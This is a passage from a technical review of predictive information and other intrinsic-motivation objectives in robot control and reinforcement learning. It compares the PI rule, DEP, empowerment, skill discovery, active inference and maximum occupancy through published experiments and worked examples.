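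The robot's forward motion is a limit cycle, a repeating pattern to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Backward motion is another limit cycle of the same equations. The robot can also stand still, and its starting state determines which of the three behaviours it settles into. At one setting, it travels at 0.35 metres per second in either direction. With stiffer springs and slower neurons, its wheels switch direction irregularly, and its path looks exploratory.

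Like the simulated chain, the robot has no sensor for walls but reverses when it hits one, because the wall disrupts the forward cycle. The forward cycle becomes possible again once the robot has moved away, but the robot stays in the backward cycle because it is also stable. Sándor and colleagues repeated the collision on rough surfaces, and the robot reversed reliably. They could also reverse it without a wall by momentarily flipping the sign of the neurons' internal states.

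The single neuron under the PI rule needs a changing bias to leave its forward state, whereas the Lego robot's parameters stay fixed. The two robots would behave much alike at the wall, but on open floor the robot with the PI rule would eventually reverse by itself, while the Lego robot in its regular mode would keep going.

Rules other than the PI rule can also make a robot stop when it is held. *The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (Sándor, Jahn and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated barrel that rolls because a weight slides along a rod inside it. One neuron controls the weight, and the neuron's threshold adapts as the barrel moves. At some settings, the rolling and the changes in threshold depend on each other, so holding the barrel still or fixing the threshold stops both. The barrel contrasts less clearly with PI-driven robots than the Lego robot does, because one can also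 justify its way of adapting the threshold with information theory, though not with PI.

### Whether predictive information is necessary

The Lego robot shows that a physical machine can travel and turn back at walls without maximizing PI. A steadily turning wheel still has a high PI, because it passes through all its angles in a predictable order, like the four-state cycle in the first section. The same probably holds for the arm's circles and shaking. Purposeful-looking movement is both varied and regular, so it may generally have a fairly high PI even when the robot isn't programmed to raise it.

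An adaptive rule doesn't have to be derived from PI to work with unfamiliar bodies. DEP found movements for several combinations of arm and object without being designed for any of them. The Lego robot doesn't support this conclusion, because its designers, like those of the chain, chose a controller made for turning wheels, which would not make Stumpy hop.

All three controllers need strong enough feedback through the body to produce movement. The PI rule raises the feedback by itself, Der and Martius set it with κ, and the Lego robot stops if its simulated springs are too weak. Strong feedback may explain more of the lifelike behavior than the particular objective does.

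The PI rule may still be better at producing variety. Its parameters don't settle, and the simulated humanoid kept moving on to new patterns. DEP tends to converge on one cycle, although in practice the connections seldom become completely constant, and a disturbance can push the robot into another cycle. All the experiments with the arm used DEP. A fair comparison would require running both rules on the same physical robot for the same length of time.

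### Weaknesses of the hardware evidence

The evidence from physical robots comes from very few machines. For the PI rule, it comes mainly from Stumpy and a small rolling robot that Scheunemann and colleagues later tested with human participants. Georg Martius helped develop both the PI rule and DEP, and he also took part in the tests on Stumpy and the arm.

Much of the published record is video, with six clips of Stumpy and eleven of the arm in the 2017 paper. The clips show that movements occurred, but not how often they occur or how many runs ended with the robot lying on its side. The notes to the Stumpy videos acknowledge that the robot fell and that people picked it up, moved it to another place, and loaded the wok, first with books to steady it and later with a solid weight. The two papers on the arm describe the wiping differently. One says that the patterns "emerge automatically",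 and the other says that someone can manipulate the arm into wiping, so a person may have started some of these movements by hand.

Der and Martius say that their controller contains no information specific to the robot. Starting every connection at zero does avoid building in a movement, but they added delayed readings specifically to encourage periodic movement, and the delay favors some rhythms over others. The program counts the delayed readings with the opposite sign when it calculates b. With a delay of half a second, the current and delayed contributions add up for a movement that repeats once a second and cancel for one that repeats twice a second. The object can still pull the arm toward a different rhythm.

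The choice of sensors matters even more. While the motors hold the tendons at a constant length, a swinging weight affects only the springs. If the sensors had measured only tendon length, the controller would have received no signal from the weight's pull, and with all connections at zero the arm would have stayed still.

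## Adding predictive information to a task reward

The robots described so far had no task. In 2013, Zahedi and colleagues tested whether predictive information (PI) helps a robot learn one. They scored simulated robots on both task success and the PI in their sensor readings. Adding PI to the score made learning much faster on the hardest task and had no effect on an easy one. By the end of training, robots scored with PI performed about as well as those scored on the task alone, or worse.

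### Reinforcement learning and its rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from scores instead of examples of correct actions. The robot acts according to its policy and receives a number, the reward, after each step or at the end of an attempt. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

J = E[Σ dᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at time t, and d is a discount factor. If d is below 1, later rewards count for less. Zahedi and colleagues score whole attempts, called episodes, without discounting.

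Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime. Zahedi and colleagues also require that the reward not depend on a task. The two definitions give different results when a robot can sense its own success. In the first of the three tasks below, balancing a pole, the controller receives the complete state of the machine, so it could compute the task reward itself. That reward is intrinsic by Belikov's definition but not by Zahedi and colleagues' definition, though they admit that the line between internal and external is artificial in this case.

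The combined reward is a simple sum,

R = R_task + β R_PI

where β sets how much the PI counts. The researchers justify adding the two by pointing out that task rewards are often sums already, for example of a term for speed and a term for low energy use. They had not used PI as a reward with the robot chains, and they regarded doing so now as a preliminary step. Their longer-term plan was to let the PI gradient replace the random trial and error by which such algorithms explore.

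### Learning from whole episodes

Their learning method, policy gradients with parameter-based exploration, treats a controller as a list of numbers: its connection strengths and biases. It draws a random change ε for the whole list, runs one episode with the change added and one with it subtracted, and compares the total rewards, r⁺ and r⁻. Each number μᵢ then moves toward the better version:

Δμᵢ = α εᵢ (r⁺ − r⁻) / (2m − r⁺ − r⁻)

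where α is the learning rate and m is the highest reward so far. Suppose that raising a connection by 0.3 earns 120 points, lowering it by 0.3 earns 80, and the record is 200. With α = 0.5, the connection grows by 0.03. The method also adjusts the typical size of the random changes as it goes along.

If both episodes earn the same reward, the controller does not change. This often happens when the task reward is sparse, meaning zero for nearly everything the robot might do. Adding a PI term can break the tie, because two failed attempts seldom have exactly the same PI.

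The controller does not change during an episode, and the program calculates the PI only afterwards. These experiments therefore test PI only as a score, without the rapid updating that kept the ring rolling.

For each task, the researchers chose the learning settings that worked best without an intrinsic reward and used them for all the other runs, which favors the robots without PI.

### Swinging up a pole

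In the first task, a pole hangs from a hinge on a cart, and the controller has to swing it up and balance it by pushing the cart back and forth. An episode has 2,000 steps and lasts 20 seconds. At each step, if the pole is within 5 degrees of upright, the controller earns 2 points minus the cart's distance from the center. Otherwise, it earns nothing.

Zahedi and colleagues calculated the PI from the pole's angle alone and divided it by its maximum possible value. They tried weights of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 and 5% of the highest possible task reward, which is 4,000 points. At 5%, the PI term could add at most 200 points, equal to the reward for one second of perfect balancing.

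They chose this task partly because it conflicts with PI. A balanced pole's angle barely varies, so its PI is close to zero. Before the controller can balance the pole, however, it has to learn that swinging the pole up is worthwhile, and the PI term rewards swinging.

Zahedi and colleagues ran each setting 100 times for 10,000 batches, where a batch is one update of the controller after four episodes. During the first 4,000 batches, every PI weight above zero made learning faster. Then the runs without PI overtook those with a weight of 5%. By about 5,000 batches, they had also caught up with or slightly passed the runs at 2.5% and 3.75%. Only the runs at 1.25% stayed ahead. Zahedi and colleagues say the results are not significant.

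These numbers are for the most successful of four network designs. The paper plots only averages, because successful controllers earn far more reward than failed ones. A higher average may mean only that more of the 100 runs found the solution, not that the successful ones balanced better.

### Walking on flat ground and escaping from a trap

The second task was to make a simulated six-legged robot, or hexapod, walk. The researchers deliberately made learning easy. They used a controller with a built-in rhythm generator that was known to work for a similar task, and copied the same leg controller to all six legs, which left only 32 numbers to learn. The reward was the distance between the robot's start and end points, so even a slight improvement in gait raised the reward slightly.

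Calculating the predictive information (PI) of all 12 joint angles together would have taken too long, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of sensors. The researchers instead added up the PI of 20 randomly chosen pairs of joints. Neither the PI term nor its weight made any noticeable difference. All the robots learned to walk within 250 batches, and the averages and spread over 100 runs were almost identical.

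For the third task, the researchers put a different hexapod in the middle of a square trap. Its controller was a single-layer network with 156 adjustable numbers and no built-in rhythm or information about the robot's body. The reward was the robot's distance from the trap after 25 seconds if it had escaped, and zero otherwise. The walls were 0, 10 or 20 cm high, and the robot's lower leg was 45 cm long. The researchers gave predictive information a weight of between 0 and 25% and ran each setting 30 times. For weights of 0 and 1%, they reported how many batches the robots needed to learn to escape.

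| Height of the walls | Batches without an intrinsic reward | Batches with a weight of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 500 | 250 |
| 10 cm | 1,100 | 350 |
| 20 cm | 5,000 | 1,000 |

A batch is two episodes, so at the highest wall the PI term reduces the simulated movement needed from about 69 hours to 14. The advantage grows with the difficulty of the task, as one would expect if the PI term mainly helps while the task reward is still zero. Once a robot has escaped a few times, the distance it covers can guide the learning.

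But robots with an intrinsic reward did not travel farther in the end. The paper's text describes their final performance as equal or lower, while the plot caption describes it as worse.

### Predictability added little

Zahedi and colleagues repeated all three experiments with the entropy of the sensor readings in place of PI. Rewarding entropy encourages varied readings, whether or not the next reading is predictable, so the comparison shows what the second half of the PI formula contributes.

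On the pole task, entropy did better than predictive information. At every weight, it sped up learning and improved final performance. For walking, neither had an effect. In the trap, both sped up learning, with no significant difference between them.

They conclude that PI was "either equal or worse compared to the entropy in all cases". This is fair if "equal" includes the trap, but elsewhere they write that the trap results don't clearly show which is better. So only the pole task provides evidence that entropy is superior. Still, no task showed a benefit from predictability, and it would be hard to credit PI in particular with the fast escapes, since rewarding variety alone also produced them.

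They explain the pole result by saying that the machine is already regular. It has no noise, and the next angle is nearly certain once the present one is known, so the PI term has no further regularities to find. They speculate that the remaining uncertainty, which learning can't remove, dampens exploration. The choice of sensor may contribute to this. The angle alone doesn't show which way the pole is swinging, so swinging at many different speeds loses some PI, though the controller may need to try those movements.

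The trap is different because collisions and the robot's springy legs make its readings less predictable. Zahedi and colleagues argue that PI can help the robot find and exploit regularities there. That may be true, but the entropy runs produced the same result without a search for regularities.

A simpler explanation for the weaker final performance is that the weight on PI stayed constant, so a controller that had already found the task reward still gained points for movements with high PI. On the pole task, these points could never make swinging score higher than balancing, since 200 points are far fewer than 4,000. But they could reward a controller for giving up a fraction of a second of balancing, or keep the search near a controller that is good at neither swinging nor balancing. In the plots, PI rises and then falls as the robots turn from exploring to earning the task reward, but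 the reward still favors higher PI throughout.

The obvious remedy is to reduce the weight on predictive information (PI) over time. The researchers had decided against this beforehand because a fading drive didn't fit their idea of open-ended learning, but they recommended it after seeing the results. They also suggested multiplying the two rewards, or using the PI gradient in place of random exploration.

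### Steering self-organization with a reward

Some of the same people had already tried starting with a self-organizing robot and guiding its behavior, rather than adding PI to a learning algorithm that pursues a task. *Variants of guided self-organization for robot control* (Martius and Herrmann, 2012) describes three ways to do this: with rewards, with an error function for the task, or with assumptions about the symmetry of the desired movement. The robots used homeokinesis, the older rule that minimizes the time-loop error.

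A later chapter gives the details of an experiment with a ball-shaped robot. Motors inside the ball shift three weights, which makes it roll. Martius, Der and Herrmann (2014), in *Robot Learning by Guided Self-Organization*, wanted it to spin on the spot or roll in tight curves, which it rarely did by itself. They calculated a reward from its turning speed ω,

r = |ω|/3 − 1

and multiplied the time-loop error by 1 − tanh(r). This only changes how fast the controller adapts. At ω = 0, the factor is 1.76, so a robot that isn't turning soon moves on to something else. At ω = 6, it is 0.24, and the current movement lasts longer.

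Slowing down learning works as a reward because the controller is already producing the right movement at that moment and only has to keep doing so. Without the reward, the first tight curve is a new movement that the forward model predicts badly. The prediction error rises, the homeokinetic rule changes the controller faster, and the robot leaves the curve before it has become a spin. With the reward, the controller changes slowly enough for the forward model to catch up. In nearly all of 20 one-hour runs, the robot turned fast on average, and it often found the spin again after losing it.

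A reward for rolling speed had a weaker effect. It raised the average over 20 runs significantly, but some runs were no faster than those without the reward. Fast straight rolling is easy to predict, so the robot did a lot of it even without the reward.

The chapter avoids a weighted sum because the time-loop error can vary by several orders of magnitude during a run, while an error function for a task usually stays within a narrower range. A weight that suits one moment will be far too large or too small at another. Zahedi and colleagues didn't have this problem in their experiments because they scaled the PI to a fixed maximum. However, the best balance between exploring and pursuing the task can still change as the robot learns.

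*Development of goal-oriented behavior in self-learning robots* (Martius and Herrmann, 2011) reports that weak guidance worked best for several simulated robots. When the researchers used a camera to guide a wheeled robot toward balls, it learned within minutes to find and push them. When they switched off the self-organizing part and left only the guidance, the robot mostly got stuck at the walls.

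These methods work only if the reward arrives while the robot is doing the right thing, so they would not work with the trap's reward, which comes at the end of an episode. They also don't guarantee that the robot will get the highest possible reward.

### What later experiments tested

Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, took up the suggestion to multiply the rewards. Their robot, Svenja, is a simulated hexapod with 24 controllable degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and legs of unequal length, weight and strength. Its reward was based on

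r = (speed)^ξ × (PI)^(1−ξ)

with both parts scaled to similar maximum values. At ξ = 0.75, which the researchers call 25% PI, a robot that waves its legs in a predictable way without moving forward earns nothing, whereas a sum would still pay it for its PI. The product would have been useless in the trap for the same reason, because a task reward of zero cancels the PI as well. Svenja avoids this problem because it can earn a reward for forward movement at every step.

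Each of five mixtures of task reward and predictive information (PI) ran 30 times, for about 83 simulated hours per run. The robots reached the highest average, median and best-run speeds with 25% PI. With no PI, some robots learned quickly and walked well, but more than half made no significant progress. Mixtures of 75% or 100% PI did not produce fast walking.

Montúfar and colleagues think that adding predictive information (PI) to the reward smooths the search. When only speed is rewarded, the search gets stuck at many poor gaits because every small change makes the robot slower. If some of those changes raise the PI, rewarding PI as well can move the search past these gaits. Speed and PI had a correlation of 0.79 in the data, although most of the reward mixtures rewarded both.

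This is a much better result for PI than the one from 2013, but multiplication is probably not the reason. A weighted sum gave similar outcomes on Svenja. The researchers used a different learning algorithm, which updates the controller every ten seconds of simulated time, and a body much harder to coordinate than the earlier walking hexapod. They did not compare PI with plain entropy, so variety alone might again have been enough. They stopped all runs after a fixed computing time, when the robots with 50% PI were still improving, so final performance is unknown.

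Montúfar and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which Schossau, Adami and Hintze multiplied PI by a task score in an evolutionary algorithm. PI brought no substantial benefit in the study's simple two-dimensional world.

The idea of replacing random exploration has lasted longer, though with differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP), the rule behind the muscle-driven arm, instead of PI. *DEP-RL* (Schumacher, Haeufle and colleagues, 2022) used it for simulated bodies with up to 120 muscles. Random commands hardly move such a body because they cancel out. If 600 equal muscles share the work of one motor and each receives independent noise, the total force fluctuates only about 4% as much as that of the single motor. DEP moves muscles together in patterns that suit the body.

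In this method, DEP and the learned policy take turns controlling the robot within an episode. The reward depends only on the task, so exploration doesn't change what counts as success. On a reaching task with a 50-muscle arm, the success rate averaged over training was 72% with DEP and 50% without it. A simulated human with 18 muscles learned to hop with DEP, while the same algorithm without DEP never received a reward. For a running ostrich, DEP helped at first, but its average advantage disappeared later in training, although the fastest single policy was trained with DEP.

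DEP-RL is now a standard method for comparison. In *MSK-Bench*, Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated human body with 416 muscles. On six balance and posture tasks, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 57% for DynSyn-SAC, a method that builds structure into the muscle commands. On six locomotion tasks, DEP-RL succeeded 41% of the time and DynSyn-SAC 81%. The two methods differ in more than how they explore, so this comparison doesn't measure what DEP itself contributes.

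## How the objective compares with other intrinsic rewards

In experiments by Zahedi and colleagues, a reward for plain variety helped robots learn tasks at least as well as a reward for predictive information (PI). Researchers have proposed dozens of other intrinsic rewards, which differ from PI in what they measure, how far into the future they extend, what kind of model they require, and whether they serve as a reward or change the controller directly.

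### What the alternatives measure

The oldest of these rewards pays an agent for being wrong. Around 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for the errors of its own forward model φ:

r = |s′ − φ(s,a)|²

Homeokinesis also starts from the prediction error, but it adjusts the controller to keep the error small. An agent that earns a reward for errors goes where its predictions fail, and it moves on once the model has improved. It gets stuck if the error never falls. As *Curiosity driven reinforcement learning for motion planning on humanoids* recounts, Schmidhuber soon switched to rewarding learning progress:

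r = (error before a model update) − (error after it)

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later applied learning progress to physical robots. Their method divides the robot's experience into regions, tracks how fast the error falls in each, and mostly sends the robot to the region where the error falls fastest.

Information gain measures the change in an agent's beliefs. Let Θ stand for what the agent doesn't know about how its world works. The expected gain from a planned series of actions a is

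I(S_future; Θ | a)

This equals the average divergence between the agent's beliefs after the new readings and its beliefs before them. The divergence D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) is zero if p and q are the same distribution and grows as they differ. If a lamp is either always red or always green, with equal probability, the agent gains 1 bit from its first look and nothing from later looks.

PI doesn't run out in this way. The four-state cycle from the first section still scores 2 bits long after a robot has learned to predict it. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* describes exploration by PI as "stimulation-driven" and notes that it does not drive fast learning on its own.

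Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's choice of action could affect what it senses next:

Emp(s) = max I(A;S′|s)

The maximum is over all ways of choosing the action A in state s. In Belikov's example, an agent on a grid can move up, down, left or right. In the central cell, the four moves lead to four different cells, so empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves fail and leave the agent in place, so there are three possible outcomes and empowerment is 1.58 bits. Empowerment measures what the agent could do, so the agent doesn't have to use these options. Many versions replace the single action with a sequence of actions and use only the final reading.

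Skill discovery applies a similar idea to longer stretches of behavior. At the start of a run, the program draws a random label Z, called a skill, and the controller may act differently for each label. *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), a well-known method of this kind, maximizes

I(S;Z) + H(A|S,Z)

The first term is high if an observer could tell from the robot's state which skill it is using. In practice, a second network is trained to predict the skill, and the robot gets a higher reward when the prediction is correct. The second term keeps the actions varied within each skill.

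Expected free energy comes from active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which treats perception and action as parts of one process of inference. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, separate its parts. In one common version, an agent chooses the actions that minimize

G = H(S|W) − I(S;Θ) + D(p(S)‖p\*(S))

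S stands for the readings the agent expects after the planned actions, and W for the hidden state of the world. The first term, ambiguity, is high if the readings would be hard to predict even if W were known. The second is information gain. The third measures how much the expected readings differ from a preferred distribution p\*, which must be specified separately.

The maximum occupancy principle has no preferred readings and nothing to learn. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents maximize the variety of their future paths:

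V = E[Σ dᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ,aₜ))]

The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. α and β weight the two entropies, and d is the discount factor. With nine equally likely actions, the action entropy is about 2.2 nats per step. If α is 1, β is 0 and d is 0.99, an agent that acts this way forever receives a discounted total of about 220 nats. A dead agent has only one action left, so its total is zero.

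Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent in four rooms with a food source in a corner of each. Each step used a unit of energy, and the agent couldn't move when it ran out. The agent visited all four rooms, but when its energy was low it headed for food with almost no variation. A second agent, rewarded for food, stayed near one source most of the time, even though the researchers had given it enough random actions to match the first agent's survival. A random walker died before seeing much of the arena. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes the principle as inverting the usual picture, because food becomes a means to further exploration.

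Predictive information (PI) is much higher for a regular cycle through four states than for random jumps between them. Action entropy is lower for the cycle, because an agent that follows a fixed cycle never varies its choices.

### Horizon, model and use

| Objective | Horizon | Model | Usual role |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI, as used in the ring and humanoid | Two steps | A simple forward model that keeps relearning | Changes the controller directly |
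| Prediction error | One step | Forward model | Reward |
| Learning progress | A stretch of recent experience | Forward model and a record of its errors | Reward |
| Information gain | The length of a plan | Beliefs about possible worlds | Reward or score for plans |
| Empowerment | A fixed number of steps | Model of what actions lead to | Reward or score for plans |
| Skill discovery | A run with one skill | Network that guesses the skill | Reward |
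| Expected free energy | The length of a plan | Model of hidden states and sensors | Score for plans |
| Maximum occupancy | Unlimited, but discounted | Probabilities of the next state | Reward |

The last column affects whether an agent can accept a lower reward now for a higher one later. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adds up future rewards, so even a one-step reward can make an agent cross a dull corridor to reach an interesting room. The rule in the ring and the humanoid can't produce this behavior because it only follows the slope of PI from the robot's present movement.

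Biehl and colleagues show that PI does not require this. In their framework, an agent first updates its beliefs about what each possible series of actions would lead to. It then scores each series and chooses one, usually one with a high score. The intrinsic objective is used only in the scoring, so PI, empowerment or information gain can replace expected free energy without changing the rest of the framework. For PI, the score is the mutual information between the first and second halves of the expected readings, given the planned actions.

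This changes what PI rewards. An agent that knows its present state and lives in a fully predictable world already knows every reading a plan will produce. The readings have no entropy, so every plan scores zero, including the regular cycle that scores 2 bits in a recording. If the agent doesn't know its place in the cycle, the same plan scores 2 bits, because the first readings will reveal the rest. Similarly, looking twice at the lamp of unknown color has a PI of 1 bit before the agent has seen the lamp and zero afterwards. The agent's uncertainty has the same effect as pooling many runs did for the motionless robot. PI in this framework is therefore partly a form of curiosity, whereas the rule in the ring and the humanoid doesn't represent what the robot doesn't know.

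### A dark room and a screen of noise

Two imaginary situations show where the objectives differ. In the dark room, a sensor with four possible readings always gives the same one. In front of the noise screen, it gives one of the four at random each step. In both situations, the robot's actions don't affect the readings, and it has been there long enough to learn this. We assume it could also go somewhere more ordinary.

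| Objective | Dark room | Noise screen |
|---|---|---|
| PI | Zero | Zero |
| Prediction error | Zero, so the robot leaves | Permanently high, so it stays |
| Learning progress | Zero, so it leaves | Zero, so it leaves |
| Information gain | Zero, so it leaves | Zero, so it leaves |
| Empowerment | Zero, so it leaves if it can plan as far as the exit | The same |
| Skill discovery | Readings don't reveal the skill, so it leaves | The same |
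| Expected free energy | The robot may stay, depending on its preferences | Depends on preferences and on the model |
| Maximum occupancy | No reason to leave while it can move and has energy | The same if β = 0, possible attraction if β > 0 |

Prediction error fails on the noise screen because the robot can never learn to predict the next reading. Learning progress and information gain avoid this problem if the robot's model can represent the screen as random. A robot that kept finding false patterns in the noise could go on changing its beliefs for a long time.

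The dark room is a well-known objection to theories that say organisms minimize surprise. Without the preference term, expected free energy has no answer to it once there is nothing left to learn, since ambiguity is already zero there. Preferences can make the robot leave, but their effect isn't always obvious. Suppose that the robot prefers all four readings equally. With no information left to gain, the formula reduces to

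G = 2 bits − I(S;W)

The dark room then has a penalty of 2 bits, because a constant reading is far from the preferred even spread. The noise screen's penalty depends on where the robot's model places the randomness, even though the readings are identical. If the model places it in the sensor, the penalty is also 2 bits. If the model instead represents each pattern on the screen as a real state of the world that the sensor reports correctly, the penalty is zero and the screen is an ideal place to stay.

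Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested maximum occupancy on a version of the noise screen. They made one of the four rooms noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighboring location. A larger β made the room more attractive, as the formula suggests. But with β above zero, the agent could be attracted or repelled, depending on the discount factor. An agent that looks far ahead also has to reach food, which is hard in a room where its actions have no reliable effect.

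PI is zero in both situations, but a robot running the PI rule wouldn't necessarily leave. The rule changes the controller by following the gradient of PI. If no action changes the sensor readings, the sensitivity L is zero, so the controller doesn't change. A robot whose only sensor faced the dark room would therefore have no way to detect that leaving would help.

The robots in the earlier experiments would avoid this problem because they sense their own bodies. The humanoid, for example, senses only its joint angles, so darkness would not affect its sensor readings.

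A body also changes the result for the noise screen. Suppose that a robot watches the screen and has a joint with four positions, and its controller moves the joint to whichever position matches the current reading. The screen now predicts where the joint will be at the next step, which gives 2 bits of PI, as much as a regular movement through the four positions. The two-step rule pushes toward such a connection too. If the controller passes the screen's noise to the joint with strength c, the TiPI is

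½ ln(1 + L² + c²σₙ²/σₓ²)

where L is the joint's own sensitivity, and σₙ² and σₓ² are the error variances of the screen and the joint. The value rises with c, and the effect is largest when the screen is much noisier than the joint. The screen by itself has no PI, but a robot could gain some by twitching in time with it.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studies a harder case, in which an agent must choose between entertainment and knowledge. A machine has a display and an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The display shows digits that depend on the agent's button presses, in random colors. The agent already knows how the display works, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing. At the start, the agent can either play with the display or inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever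 ring but leaves the display off for good.

Rewards for surprising observations lead the agent to skip the inspection at every discount factor below 1. Empowerment does too, because the buttons control the digit on the display. A reward for rarely seen observations has the same effect once the agent's scored lifetime is at least 64 steps. In separate small examples, an agent that maximizes occupancy with equal weights looks up an important unknown fact only a third of the time, and a DIAYN agent does so at most half the time. Rewards for information gain do better. If these rewards are summed over the agent's whole life without discounting, and the number of possible worlds is finite, a policy that explores strictly better always gets more reward.

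One-step PI also fails the alarm test, because it is lower for inspecting, the more informative choice, than for repeatedly pressing the button for the higher digit. The agent's observations alternate between the display and the alarm. If it keeps pressing that button, it gets a nonzero value from the display at every other step and a zero from the silent alarm in between. This alternation is worth 1 bit of PI. After an inspection, the display stays at zero and so does the alarm, apart from one possible ring, so there is practically no PI.

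### Curiosity derived from predictive power

Still (2007), in *Information theoretic approach to interactive learning*, had proposed that an observer's model and actions should together give the greatest predictive power with the least complexity, without any reward. Still and Precup (2012), in *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, added a task reward. Their agent maximizes

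F = I(S,A;S′) + ηV − λI(A;S)

V is the expected task reward, and η sets its weight in the objective. Still and Precup suggest that a robot could set η from its battery charge, so that it would pursue rewards more when its charge is low. The last term penalizes policies that depend on the state in complicated ways.

The first term, predictive power, differs from one-step PI because it includes the action. A standard identity splits it into two parts:

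I(S,A;S′) = I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S)

The first part is one-step PI. The second part, which Belikov calls on-policy empowerment, measures how much information the action adds about the next state, beyond what the current state provides. It cannot exceed empowerment, and equals it only when the agent chooses its actions in the most informative way. An agent with high predictive power must therefore produce readings that are predictable from earlier ones, control its readings through varied choices, or do both.

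Solving for the best policy gives

π(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp{[D(p(s′|s,a)‖p(s′)) + ηQ(s,a)]/λ}

where Q is the expected task reward after action a. The divergence is large if an action leads to states that differ from the agent's usual ones in a predictable way. A small λ makes the choice nearly deterministic, but the divergence still counts. The agent thus explores even when it has stopped choosing at random, unlike agents that explore only by adding randomness to their actions.

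Still and Precup illustrate this with two states and two actions, "stay" and "flip". In the reliable state, both actions work. In the unreliable state, the agent ends up in either state with equal probability, whatever it does. With no task reward, predictive power is highest if the agent chooses "stay" 75% of the time when it is in the reliable state. It then spends two thirds of its time there but keeps visiting the other state.

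The identity above shows where this predictive power comes from. The values in the table are for a long run under each policy:

| Chance of staying in the reliable state | One-step PI | Added by the action | Predictive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.04 bits | 0.54 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| 0% | 0.25 bits | 0 bits | 0.25 bits |

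At the best setting, nearly all of the predictive power comes from the agent's control. (Still and Precup give the maximum as about 1.25 bits, but two states can carry at most 1 bit.)

They also argue against using PI alone by reporting that an agent maximizing one-step PI would always stay in the reliable state. That isn't true over a long run, because an agent that never leaves a state has a PI of zero. The highest one-step PI comes from leaving the reliable state every time. If the current share of time in each state is held fixed, as in their derivation, always staying and always leaving give the same PI. Their broader point still holds, since one-step PI favors a rigid policy in this world and including the action favors a flexible one.

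Predictive power does not always rule out rigid behavior. In another of Still and Precup's examples, the agent can switch reliably between two states. Choosing at random whether to stay or switch gives 1 bit of predictive power, all from control, while switching every time also gives 1 bit, all from one-step PI. They argue that their equations select the random policy, which they call "clever random". The paper contains only small worked examples like this one, so it doesn't show whether the method helps an agent learn a difficult task.

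### Representing predictive information

An agent can also use PI to decide what to remember. Lee, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, trained simulated bodies to perform tasks from camera images. Most of what a camera records is useless for predicting what comes next, so they trained part of the network to compress the past into a summary Z. The training minimizes

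c I(X;Z|Y) − I(Y;Z)

X contains the past images and the next few actions, and Y contains the images and task rewards that follow. The first term penalizes a summary for including details of the past that don't help predict the future, and c sets the strength of this penalty. The second term encourages a summary that predicts the future.

Unlike in the ring or the humanoid, the agent here chooses its actions to earn the task reward, and it earns nothing extra for varied or predictable readings. If it stood still, the summary would be very simple, and no term in the compression formula would make it move. In front of a noise screen, the summary should leave out the noise.

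Lee and colleagues' agents learned faster than several strong competitors on most of nine tasks. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, with a maximum score of 1,000, their agent scored 460 after 100,000 steps, while the two best competitors in their table each scored 344. After 500,000 steps it scored 801, and the best competitor scored 715. On a walking task, however, it scored 514 after 100,000 steps, and the leader scored 612. These complete systems differ in many ways, so Lee and colleagues also varied the compression within their own system. Some compression improved performance, but too much reduced it. In the best cheetah agent, the summary kept about 6 nats of useless detail, compared with about 947 without compression.

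In one task, an arm has to reach a target that stays in place during each attempt. Without random shifts of the training images, the summary recorded the target but left out the arm. The target's position was enough to tell which future belonged to which past, so including the arm would not have improved the training score. A summary can therefore do well on a practical estimate of predictive information and still omit what the agent needs for control.

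### Self-organized movement as a source of experience

*DEP-RL* takes a third approach, using self-organized movement only as experience to learn from. Schumacher and colleagues use a version of differential extrinsic plasticity (DEP) with a bias that moves against the current output, as the single neuron's bias does under the PI rule. This bias keeps strong commands from holding the joints at their limits.

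At first, DEP controls the body alone, and the learning algorithm stores these movements as its first experience. Later, DEP takes over at random moments, each time for a fixed period. Ou and colleagues describe this method as adding DEP's commands to those of the learned policy, but Schumacher and colleagues report that adding the two made the behavior chaotic and hindered learning.

How much DEP helps depends on what else the algorithm can do. Hindsight experience replay is a standard method that treats a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever the body ended up. The table shows success rates averaged over training:

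| Reaching task | Neither | DEP | Hindsight replay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arm, 6 muscles | 62% | 95% | 85% | 93% |
| Human arm, 50 muscles | 50% | 72% | 65% | 82% |
| Ostrich neck, 52 muscles | 0% | 42% | 88% | 90% |

On the ostrich neck, DEP makes learning possible, but hindsight replay works much better, and adding DEP to it helps little. On the human arm, the two methods complement each other. Hindsight replay can't help with running because it needs a target to relabel. In the running task, all five simulated humans trained with DEP learned to alternate their legs, compared with only one of five trained without it.

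DEP itself contains no reward for variety. However, Schumacher and colleagues chose its settings to maximize the entropy of the human arm's joint positions, then used the same settings to test exploration on other arms. The researchers therefore optimized for variety once, in advance, and the robot did not have to pursue it while learning.

### Comparisons from 2026

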